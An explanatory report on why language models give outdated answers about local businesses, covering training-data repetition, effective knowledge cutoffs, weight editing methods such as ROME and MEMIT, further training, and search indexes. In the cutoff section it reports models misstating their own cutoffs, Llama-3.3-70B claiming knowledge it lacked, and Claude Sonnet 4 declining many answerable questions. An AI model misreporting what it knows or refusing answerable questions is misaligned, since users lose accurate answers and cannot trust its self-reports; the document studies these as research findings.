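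Older businesses may be less likely to close because businesses become sturdier with age, or because the weak ones close first. Nakamura and Steinsson had to deal with the second possibility for prices, since mixing items that change at different rates makes the chance of a price change appear to fall over time even if it doesn't fall for any single item. Under either explanation, a café that opened last spring is riskier for an assistant to recommend from memory than one that has been there since 1995.

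Researchers disagree about when a business is most likely to close. Luo and Stark found that the risk peaked in the second year, perhaps because owners can live off their starting money during the first. In six of the ten Foursquare cities, established venues closed more often than new ones, but a method that counts fading popularity as closure would tend to produce that result.

Some changes also follow the calendar. Prices are most likely to change in the first quarter of the year, and for services Nakamura and Steinsson found a large spike in the chance of a price change twelve months after the previous one. A museum that sets its admission fee every January will probably charge the same in November as it did in February, but a fee from the previous November is much less likely to be current.

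The model also doesn't allow for facts that change back. Under the 2013 timetable for the Mount Misen ropeway, a remembered closing time of 17:30 became wrong every December and right again every March. Similarly, in the four groups of goods where sales matter most, 60% to 86% of prices returned to their old level after a one-month sale. No value of λ can describe these reversals, so a better model for such facts would store the timetable or the regular price along with its exceptions.

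Shocks change many facts at once. Multiplying the probabilities for a listing assumed that its fields change independently, but in 2020 a restaurant might have shortened its hours and raised its prices in the same month. The errors are then concentrated in fewer listings, so more listings stay fully correct than the multiplication suggests.

The pandemic raised the rate of permanent business closures only briefly. The quarterly rate rose from 2.9% to 4.0% in the spring of 2020, then fell to 2.8% in the summer. The share of new businesses that last five years changed little. According to Sherwood News (2025), 51.6% of firms founded in March 2019 were still operating in March 2024, compared with 50.6% of those founded in 2013 at the same age.

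Temporary closures were far more common. Establishments that shut that spring had employed 2.9 million people, but only 1.15 million of those jobs were at places that shut for good. The other 60% or so were at businesses that had staff again within about a year. A model that learned in April 2020 that one of these businesses had closed would have been out of date as soon as the business reopened.

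## Why a trained model holds old facts

The half-lives in the last table start from the date of a model's information. For many facts, that date is earlier than the knowledge cutoff, sometimes by years.

### How a fact enters the weights

Developers collect web pages, remove some of the duplicates and low-quality text, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. No step checks whether the passage is still true, and the date of the page usually has no effect unless it appears in the text.

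In a made-up example, Rosa owns a café for eight years, and about 50 pages a year (reviews, directory entries, blog posts) name Rosa as the owner. Five months before the training cutoff, Rosa sells the café to Tomas, and 20 pages name the new owner. The training data then contains about 400 pages naming Rosa and 20 naming Tomas.

For each token, training penalises the model by the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives Rosa a probability of p and Tomas 1 − p, the total penalty over the 400 pages naming Rosa and the 20 naming Tomas is −400 ln p − 20 ln(1 − p). This is smallest when p = 400/420, or about 95%. A model that has learned these pages perfectly therefore gives the previous owner a probability of about 95%, and an assistant that always picks the likeliest name will answer "Rosa" every time. At 50 new pages a year, Tomas would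 have to own the café for eight years before as many pages named him as Rosa, even if nobody published another page naming her.

The 20 newer pages still have an effect. Suppose 20 of the 420 pages mention 2025, and 15 of those name Tomas. After the words "In 2025, the owner is", the best probability for Tomas is 15/20, or 75%. The same weights can therefore produce either owner's name, depending on how the user words the question.

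The example shows the direction of repetition's effect, but its percentages are not predictions, because a neural network does more than count pages. It might learn more from one clear sentence about the sale than from 20 passing mentions, or it might never memorise a name that appears 20 times among trillions of tokens.

### From ageing skills to ageing facts

Researchers first studied the problem as a loss of skill. Temporal misalignment is the mismatch between the period a model was trained on and the period it is asked about. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured its effect on eight tasks in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on examples from one period, tested it on another, and compared it with a model trained on examples from the test period. On F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 100, guessing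 a US politician's party from a tweet got worse by as much as 40 points over five years. Predicting the star rating of a Yelp review got worse by about one point.

The Yelp result is little evidence that a model's remembered facts about restaurants stay accurate, because the task only requires understanding the review. People praise and complain about meals in much the same words from year to year, and the model never had to identify whether the restaurant was still open.

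In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) wrote 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers change, such as which club a footballer plays for. They trained one version of Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018, and another on the same news with the year in front of each passage, as in "year: 2014". Adding the year raised the F1 score from 28.1 to 29.6 on questions about the training years, and from 19.8 to 22.2 on questions about 2019 and 2020.

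These gains are small, but the pattern of errors fits the café example. Compared with models trained on a single year, the undated model did better on long-lasting facts and worse on facts that had lasted less than five years. When it was wrong and the dated model was right, it had often picked a name that was more prominent over the whole training period, which Dhingra and colleagues call averaging.

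A model can be weak on recent facts, even those from the period its training data covers. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) used 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, to check which year's answers a model matched best. For Meta's Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, the best year was 2019. Other researchers expected models to be weakest on the distant past, because the web has more recent documents than old ones.

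These findings are compatible if a model's answers depend mainly on the amount of text about a period. Few web pages describe 2005, and text about the last months before a cutoff has not yet had time to accumulate through reviews, copies and later mentions. A model would then be at its best for a period in between. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes both a "Forgotten Past" of older facts that current pages rarely mention and a "New Tail" of facts that emerged after the cutoff.

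Zhao and colleagues then tested whether Llama 2 had learned the newer answers. They trained it further on 5,000 questions that contained no dates, paired with their 2022 answers. They chose questions the model could already sometimes answer correctly when prompted with the year. On new questions from different Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62% in relative terms. The further training hadn't included the answers to these test questions, so many of them must already have been in the weights, and the training had mainly changed which year the model answered for.

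Tuning the model back towards 2010 also worked, raising its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original. In another variant, the model learned to answer from the latest year for which it seemed to know the answer, and to name that year. This is more useful for questions about a café's opening hours, since the latest year for which a model knows them will differ from one business to the next.

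### Stated and effective cutoffs

A developer's stated cutoff is a single date for the whole model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines an effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that most closely matches what the model learned. A model could therefore have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and an earlier one for restaurant directories.

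Cheng and colleagues estimated a model's effective cutoff using monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln p per token, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token, so it is lower when the model predicts the text better. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff.

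The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Because the data was public, Cheng and colleagues could examine it, and they found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new editions still contain a lot of old text. The software that removes duplicates had also missed copies that differed only in small details, such as spacing or citation numbers.

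A model can learn outdated text from copies on other sites even when its training data excludes the original website. FalconRW's training data left out wikipedia.org, but the model still matched Wikipedia best as it stood around January 2020, because other sites had copied the text. Similarly, a model could learn a café's old directory entry from copies after the directory itself had corrected it.

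The strongest evidence that repetition matters comes from Pythia, a family of open models. Their standard training data contains three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their effective cutoff falls in that month. In a version trained on deduplicated data, which lacked the extra copies, the sharp match to March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This comparison is close to an experiment on the number of copies, but deduplication also changed the rest of the data.

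On *New York Times* articles, by contrast, the perplexity of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested started to rise in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. A report of a new event has no earlier version to compete with. A café's details are more like an edited Wikipedia page, where the new sentence may differ from the old one only in the owner's name or the closing time.

If local facts lag the stated cutoff by about three years, as Llama 2's best year did, the survival rates calculated earlier would be much lower. A model 18 months past its cutoff would have information that is four and a half years old. At the 8% annual closure rate, 69% of the businesses in its training data would still be open, compared with 88% without the lag. About 3% of service prices would be unchanged, instead of 32%. But nobody has measured the lag for local facts, and all these models were trained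 several years ago, so developers may have improved their data since.

### Models that misreport their own cutoffs

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many developers do not provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cutoff from a model's answers alone. Its 1,713 questions, about seven a week, cover news between January 2021 and October 2025. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A language model drafted the questions from news reports, and the researchers rejected those that a model could answer without knowing about the event.

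The language model that drafted the questions also scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how closely it matches the reference answer. An algorithm then puts the scores in date order and looks for points where the average suddenly changes. It can find several changepoints, whereas a stated cutoff is a single date. Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected changepoints |
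|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |

Only GPT-4o's three dates agree. Grok-4's knowledge extended about a year past the cutoff it reported, and gpt-oss-120b's about two years past. A model cannot directly inspect its training data, so it has to learn its cutoff from text. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It may have learned that date from the many pages about early ChatGPT, though this is a guess.

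The double changepoints are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest its main training data may have ended in early 2023, with a smaller amount of newer text added later. But the model declined to answer 47% of the questions about the middle period, up from 29%, so some of the drop could be due to caution.

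Models from nine developers also show a drop in February 2023. This suggests a shared cause, such as a common source of web data, or a change in the difficulty of the questions. Grok-4 shows no drop then, which is evidence against harder questions being the full explanation, although a stronger model might still have answered them correctly.

For some newer models, the stated cutoff is fairly accurate. On the benchmark's live leaderboard, Pęzik and colleagues list GPT-5 with a stated cutoff of September 2024 and changepoints in June and October of that year. Gemini 3 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025 and a changepoint a month earlier. The gap is larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a stated cutoff of August 2025 but whose score fell from 1.50 on events in December 2024 to 0.21 on events in March 2025. Anthropic publishes both a "reliable knowledge" cutoff and a training-data cutoff,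 according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), so the stated date may be the later of the two.

How recent a model's knowledge is also depends on the subject. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used multiple-choice questions about monthly economic figures, share prices and US interest-rate decisions. They excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for periods after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, although its last drop on the news questions was in September 2023. It still claimed to know the answers for periods up to early 2023. An assistant with that pattern would give confident but wrong answers about the period in which its knowledge had thinned out.

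GPT-5's measured cutoff in the same test matched its stated one, but the model understated its knowledge of individual facts. It answered 76% of the questions correctly but reported knowing the answers to only 38%. Neither a stated cutoff nor a model's report of its own knowledge is therefore a safe guide to the age of a particular fact.

### A redrawn map of Vietnam

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) comes closest to measuring how language models handle local facts. It tested whether models reflected Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025, which merged 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards (the smallest units) with 3,321. Every postal address lost its district, and most changed in other ways too.

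At least 20 of the 67 tested models knew about the reform. Yet when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding only a post-reform date to the questions raised the share of new answers to as much as 100%. As in the café example, the models had learned both answers and gave the old one unless the question pointed to the new period.

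Where the date appears may also matter. Some assistants receive today's date in a system prompt, the instructions a developer adds before the user's question. Phan and Nguyen tested this on 80 addresses with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. With reasoning switched on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The follow-up used single runs, and the two results differ in both reasoning and the date's position, so they cannot show which mattered more. They do suggest that putting today's date in the system prompt will often fail to make an assistant use its newest information.

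Phan and Nguyen did not examine the models' training data, so the volume of old text is only a likely explanation. The wording of the questions may also contribute. An address that names an abolished district resembles old pages more than new ones and could steer the model towards the old province. Asking about a café by its former name would have the same effect.

Software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code, also change, and old programs that use them stay online. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries. Accuracy was about the same across versions for functions that had never changed, but for functions that had changed it fell as the versions became newer, by 5 to 10 points even for the strongest models.

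Closeness to the knowledge cutoff did not explain the decline. Cipollone and colleagues suspect the cause is training, in which models learn from code for many versions at once with nothing to distinguish them. Accuracy fell almost in parallel for three sizes of Qwen3.5, although the larger models were more accurate throughout. Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference, whereas stating the date in the Vietnamese questions did. This may be because web pages often mention a date near a fact, while code seldom states the library version next to the line that depends on it.

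### Why a café should fare worse than a prime minister

After Tomas takes over the business from Rosa, only about four new pages a month name him, and the 400 that name Rosa stay as they were. A reviewer from 2019, for example, has no reason to go back and change the owner's name. By contrast, many of the articles about a new prime minister also describe the previous one as "former".

Results for office-holders fit this account. In a 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues, as summarised by Phan and Nguyen, the older name scored higher in only 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes of office-holder where the model could still recover the newer name. In Vietnam, most of the models with knowledge of the reform failed to give the new province in the great majority of their answers. The reform was national news, but very few pages would have placed any one old ward in its new province. The two studies used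 different models, languages and scoring, so the comparison is suggestive and does not measure the effect of fame.

Outdated answers should be most common for places with a middling amount of coverage, where the old fact appeared in text for years and the new one has appeared only a few times, as when a popular restaurant has just changed hands. If a kiosk appears on only three pages, a model may never memorise any owner, so it has no outdated answer to give and can only decline or invent a name. That would fit the five-city audit, in which neighbourhoods with fewer reviews had more unmatched restaurant names.

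Removing duplicates more thoroughly would help in some cases. If most of the 400 pages were copies of one directory entry and the software removed them, Rosa's lead might shrink to a few dozen pages. More thorough removal would still leave hundreds of separate reviews that each mention Rosa in different words.

All of this is inference when applied to businesses. The studies that measured models' factual knowledge mostly chose well-documented subjects. Dhingra and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each type of fact, Cheng and colleagues used the most-edited Wikipedia pages, and the stories behind LLMLagBench had appeared in ten news outlets on average. Pęzik and colleagues plan versions of LLMLagBench based on regional news, starting with Poland. Because the training data of some open models is public, researchers could also test cafés directly by counting the pages that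 name a café's old owner and those that name its new one, then asking the model who owns it.

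## Correcting the model itself by editing and further training

If a model names Rosa as the café's owner because 400 pages name Rosa and only 20 name Tomas, its developer can wait for the next full training run or try to correct that one answer now. The second option is knowledge editing, or changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact without changing its other answers. Researchers can do this fairly well for a single fact, but the model's answers about related facts often don't update to match, and many methods break down after a few hundred edits in a row.

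### How ROME changes an owner

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

ROME starts by finding where the model looks up a fact. A language model passes the tokens of a prompt through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Suppose the prompt is "The owner of the Harbour Café is". The search runs the model three times. In the first run, the model answers "Rosa". In the second, random noise is added to the café's name, and the model no longer gives that answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores the numbers from the first run at one layer and one token, to see whether "Rosa" comes back.

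Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward part's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

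ROME then treats one weight matrix in such a layer, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model has just read "Harbour Café". The value is what the matrix returns, Wk, which carries the model's memories of the café. ROME computes k by averaging over about 50 short random texts that end in the café's name. It then searches for a new value v that would make the model say "Tomas", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Harbour Café is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that k returns v:

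W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarises the keys already in the store. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are those keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. Of all the matrices that return v for this key, W′ disturbs the stored pairs least.

A toy example with two numbers per key shows why C matters. The first number represents a feature the café shares with many others in town, and the second represents a feature almost unique to it. The café has both, so its key is (1, 1). The two numbers in a value measure support for Rosa and Tomas, in that order. The matrix currently returns (1, 0) for this key, and the edit should make it return (0, 1). Let C be diagonal, with 9 for the common feature and 1 for the rare one.

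Then C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1), the denominator is 10/9, and Λ is (−0.9, 0.9). The edit adds (−0.1, −0.9) to Rosa's row of the matrix and (0.1, 0.9) to Tomas's row. The café's key now returns (0, 1). The result for a neighbouring café with the key (1, 0) shifts towards Tomas by 0.1, compared with 0.5 if the formula left out C. Including C concentrates the change on what is distinctive about the edited café.

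In this formula, the key depends only on the café's name, so the owner, the opening hours and the price of a coffee all share it. A later edit to the hours replaces v with another vector, and the search for that vector does nothing to preserve an earlier edit to the owner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for making several edits to the same subject. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

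### Editing in bulk or outside the weights

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts in one batch, whereas ROME changes one at a time. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the old and new key-value pairs together, rather than requiring each key to return exactly the new value, and spreads the change across several layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT produced the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact after another. *MindBridge* (2025) describes a later method, AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that should not affect the model's other knowledge.

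Other editing methods leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), attaches a codebook to one layer, and each entry has a key, a replacement output and a radius. If the layer's input for a new question falls within the radius of a stored key, the layer returns the replacement. Otherwise it works as usual. *WISE* (2024) stores edits in a second, trainable memory and adds a router that chooses between that memory and the original weights.

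### Tests of an edit, and the ripple problem

An edited model should give the new answer to the question in the edit (reliability), give it when a user words the question differently (generalisation), and leave unrelated answers alone (locality). ROME did well on all three in a test on GPT-2 XL, which used 7,500 deliberately false facts that the model could not have learned in training. After practically every edit, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it still rated the right answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on the new fact, reduced that to 40.4%.

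But when a café gets a new owner, other answers should change too, such as who a supplier should contact or who sets the menu. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these follow-on changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* tests for them in six ways, adapted here to the café example.

| Test | Question after the sale | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
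| Logical generalisation | Which café does Tomas own? | The Harbour Café |
| Composition through the new owner | Where does the café's owner live? | Tomas's town |
| Composition from another subject | Who owns the café where Ana works? | Tomas |
| Alias | Who owns "the Harbour"? | Tomas |
| Preservation | Who else owns a share? | The same partner as before |
| Other relations | What street is the café on? | The same street as before |

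Cohen and colleagues found that ROME, MEMIT and a third editor averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model, after excluding failed edits and questions the model could not answer beforehand. Accuracy on aliases was higher, at 86.8% or better. Leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", was much simpler and worked better overall, beating ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model.

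In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, declined to answer in 45%, and produced something wrong or unrelated in the remaining 34.5%. Correcting an outdated fact can therefore lead a model to fabricate an answer to a related question.

A real sale would be harder to handle than these tests, which use facts already in a database. Tomas's telephone number may not be in the training data, so no editing method could recover it from the weights. *ChainEdit*, a 2025 method that uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, has the same limit. The sale also doesn't establish who sets the menu, since Tomas may have kept Rosa's chef. After the edit, the model should often respond that the old contact details are now doubtful, but the ripple tests count that kind of response as a failure.

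### Ordinary questions and long runs of edits

Many of the high scores for model editing come from lenient tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited Llama 2 to correct its wrong answers to a set of questions, then tested it as an ordinary user would. Six editing methods averaged 38.5%, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

One reason is teacher forcing, in which the test feeds the model the correct answer as it goes along. If the answer is "Tomas Ferrer" and the model starts with "Rosa", the test still supplies "Tomas" and may then give credit for "Ferrer". The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, so a model that wrote "Tomas Ferrer and Rosa Vidal" would pass. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 finish its answers normally, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

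The 38.5% average covers a wide range of scores. GRACE scored 1.2% on Llama 2, while ROME scored 58.5% and a form of fine-tuning called FT-M scored 61.1%. A developer who needed to correct a single fact could reasonably try ROME or FT-M and check the result.

Results are much worse after long sequences of edits. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT each succeeded on at most 0.2% of questions on every model tested. FT-M averaged 40.5% but preserved only 0.4% to 20.4% of unrelated answers, depending on the model. MEMIT does better when it makes all its edits in one batch, but neither method reached 30% success for 1,000 edits to Llama 3 at any batch size.

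A local assistant would reach such numbers quickly. If the 4,776 venues in the two Bali tourist areas changed their name or use at Málaga's rate of 11% a year, the model would need about 525 edits a year for those areas alone. Changes to hours and prices would add many more.

The largest test, by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, used 506,035 questions and answers based on changes to Wikidata, a public database, over five months of 2024. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates, and WISE had returned to its pre-edit accuracy by 10,000 updates. Retrieval was almost three times as accurate as the editors on the updated questions and at most doubled the response time. The comparison favored retrieval, however, because its memory contained the exact test questions. Its accuracy was 78.6% on rephrased questions,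 and it found both facts needed for only 10% of the questions that required two.

Newer work has not closed the gap. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that most weight editors' scores still fell to near zero over a long sequence of edits. AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 69.5% on the edited questions, but only 8.6% on questions that required using the new fact. A simple retrieval method called SCR outperformed every weight editor tested.

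Editing may work even less well on models that reason step by step. On one such model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, AlphaEdit succeeded 46% of the time after a sequence of edits, compared with 90% for SCR. Ren and colleagues found that an edit could make the model produce the right next token, but that its reasoning could then return to the outdated fact.

Ren and colleagues' explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that a layer's internal states vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. A shift that is negligible in one direction can therefore overwhelm the normal signal in another, and edits that shift the states in the same direction add up. If an edit shifts the states by c in some direction, the shift's relative size is R = √n·|c|/σ, where σ reflects how much n sample states normally vary in that direction. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest σ is about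 128 million times the smallest. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. ROME's reliability fell as R rose (rank correlation −0.86), but AlphaEdit's showed no clear relationship (−0.20).

Edits can also change how a model treats search results. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then asked the model about facts it had not edited. For each question, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Its accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and 47.1% after cautious fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning did not change its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

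Correcting a thousand cafés this way could therefore make an assistant worse at choosing between pages about all the others. Anand's documents conflicted far more than ordinary search results would, so the damage in normal use may be smaller. But in three of the five combinations of model and editor, the MMLU score itself fell to chance while the usual measure of edit success stayed at 100%.

Some recent methods seem to hold up better under repeated updates. *ManiEdit* (2026), whose main tests used 500 edits in a row, kept accuracy on three general language tasks close to its original level. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches each change through a story and practice questions, and reports only modest forgetting over five batches and no loss on MMLU. If these results hold over longer sequences, a few hundred local corrections might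 become practical, but not yet the continual updating a whole city would need.

### Further training on newer material

A developer can also continue training the model on new material without choosing which stored facts to change. Thede and colleagues tried this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA matched or beat the editing methods for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined. Blending the new added weights into the earlier ones after each round, with the new ones counting for 25%, kept performance stable through all 500,000 updates. Retrieval was still far more accurate. The training material consisted of ready-made questions and answers, which probably teach a changed fact more efficiently than news articles or reviews would.

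Further training could also make a model more outdated, if it teaches facts from older text. The National Library of Norway made Borealis 2 by further training Google's Gemma 4, partly on newspapers. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations* (Nicolaysen, November 2026), a preregistered comparison, tested whether Borealis 2 gave outdated legal figures more often than Gemma 4. Of the 411 questions that both models answered in a usable form, 10 got an outdated answer only from Borealis 2 and 11 only from Gemma 4. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.7 percentage points fewer outdated answers from Borealis 2 to 2.5 points more, so any increase is probably small.

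The result is weak evidence on whether further training can replace old facts. Of the 503 questions in the main set, Borealis 2 answered 14 correctly and Gemma 4 answered 23. About 5.6% of each model's usable answers were outdated, and most of the others were wrong. The models had probably never memorised most of these figures, just as they probably never memorised who owns a little-known kiosk, so they had no old figures to repeat. Nicolaysen also compared two finished models that differ in many aspects of their training, so the study can't isolate the effect of the newspapers.

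Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) test updating more directly, using medicine, in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen3-4B whether each of a set of recommendations from current cancer guidelines was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred. They turned these pairs of current and preferred answers into four kinds of training exercise. The most successful was extended matching, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers. The table shows results on 1,992 cancer-staging cases and on a separate test of general medical help.

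| Update to Qwen3-4B | Cancer staging | General medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training with extended matching | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Training with the three other formats | 61.5% to 62.7% | 0.237 to 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Editing with RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Extended matching gave the largest gain, and the pattern was the same in a second model. It was also the only kind of update in the table that clearly raised the general score, while both editing methods reduced that score by more than half.

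The study shows an advantage for grouping related cases, but it doesn't quite test the effect of contrasting old statements with new ones. All four formats included the contrast, so there was no comparison without it. The "old" answer was whatever the model preferred, which may never have been in any guideline.

An update is easy to misread, since a model can stop giving the old answer either because it has learned the new one or because the update has damaged it. Huang and colleagues ran a lung-cancer test whose answer key was itself largely outdated. After extended matching, the score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, as one would expect if the model had dropped its old answers. But AlphaEdit's score fell further, to 20.8%, with almost no gain on current staging.

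An equivalent exercise for cafés might list ten that had recently changed owners, with a single pool of old and new owners to match to them. Someone would first have to find out which cafés had changed owners.

### When an edit is worth making

Editing also requires the developer to know the correct answer already. ROME needs the café's name, the fact to change and the new answer. A developer with a reliable record that Tomas bought the café in March could simply give the model that record, with its date and source, when a user asks. The record is easier to correct if Tomas sells the café, and records can include conditions, such as the Mount Misen ropeway's winter timetable, that would otherwise need a new edit twice a year. Editing does not help the developer find out about the sale, and finding out about such changes is the hard part for most small businesses' information.

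Editing is easier to justify for an assistant that works offline, since it can't search the web. A weight edit also adds no delay to an answer. But a phone that can run a language model can usually store a small database too. At 200 bytes each, short records for all 4,776 Bali venues would take up about one megabyte. Editing makes more sense on a device where the model has to answer without any look-up, or as a fallback when the look-up fails. The developer should then apply all the corrections to a fresh copy of the original model for each release, so that damage from successive edits doesn't build up.

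Editing is most suitable for permanent changes that many people ask about and that the model keeps getting wrong. The end of the Tsukiji tuna auctions is a good example, because it is unlikely to be reversed and one correction would help many visitors. A developer could check a few dozen such edits by hand before release and also test follow-on questions, such as where the auctions take place now.

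## How a change at a business reaches an assistant that searches

An assistant that searches can give a café's new details without any change to its weights, if those details have reached a source it can search. Suppose Tomas, the owner in the made-up example, decides to close at 17:00 instead of 18:00 from 1 March and puts a new sign on the door that morning. The new time has to be copied several times before the assistant can repeat it.

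### From the door to the answer

Two days later, Tomas changes the hours on the café's business profile, the Google listing that owners can manage. The café's website shows the old time until 20 March, because Tomas has to ask a friend to edit it. A local directory copied the website in February and will copy it again on 15 May. A crawler, a program that fetches pages for a search engine's index, visits the website on the 10th of each month and the directory on the 1st.

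| Copy | Closing time it gives on 1 April | Date it becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sign on the door | 17:00 | 1 March |
| Business profile | 17:00 | 3 March |
| Café's website | 17:00 | 20 March |
| Index's copy of the website | 18:00 | 10 April |
| Directory | 18:00 | 15 May |
| Index's copy of the directory | 18:00 | 1 June |

On 1 April, an assistant that searches only the index finds 18:00 on both pages, even though the website now gives the right time. The old time stays in the index until June, three months after the change, although every program ran on schedule. The copies disagree because they were made at different times. Directories that copy one another make this worse. If a second directory copied the first on 14 May, it would keep 18:00 until its next update, and an assistant could mistake the two listings for independent confirmation.

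Some steps can lose the change altogether. The website might give the hours on two pages, and the friend might edit only one. If Tomas also renames the café, the directory's program may not match the new name to the old entry. It would then add a second entry and leave the first unchanged.

Search tools also keep temporary copies of pages, called caches, so they don't have to fetch the same page for every user. In *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) describe expiry timers as the standard way to keep these copies reasonably fresh, but argue that timers are impractical for applications that need very recent data. Keeping a page for a day hardly matters for Tomas's new hours, but it is a serious problem when a ropeway has just stopped because of wind.

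The model often receives only an extract from each page, and the extract can leave out the date or condition under which a closing time applies. If Tomas's website says "from 1 March" in a heading and the extract starts below it, the model gets a time with no date. An extract from the Mount Misen leaflet could leave out the winter note in the same way.

An answer can also become outdated between the question and the visit. A user who asks on 27 February about a visit on 2 March will get 18:00 from every source, which is correct that day but wrong by 2 March. Only an announcement in advance could prevent that error.

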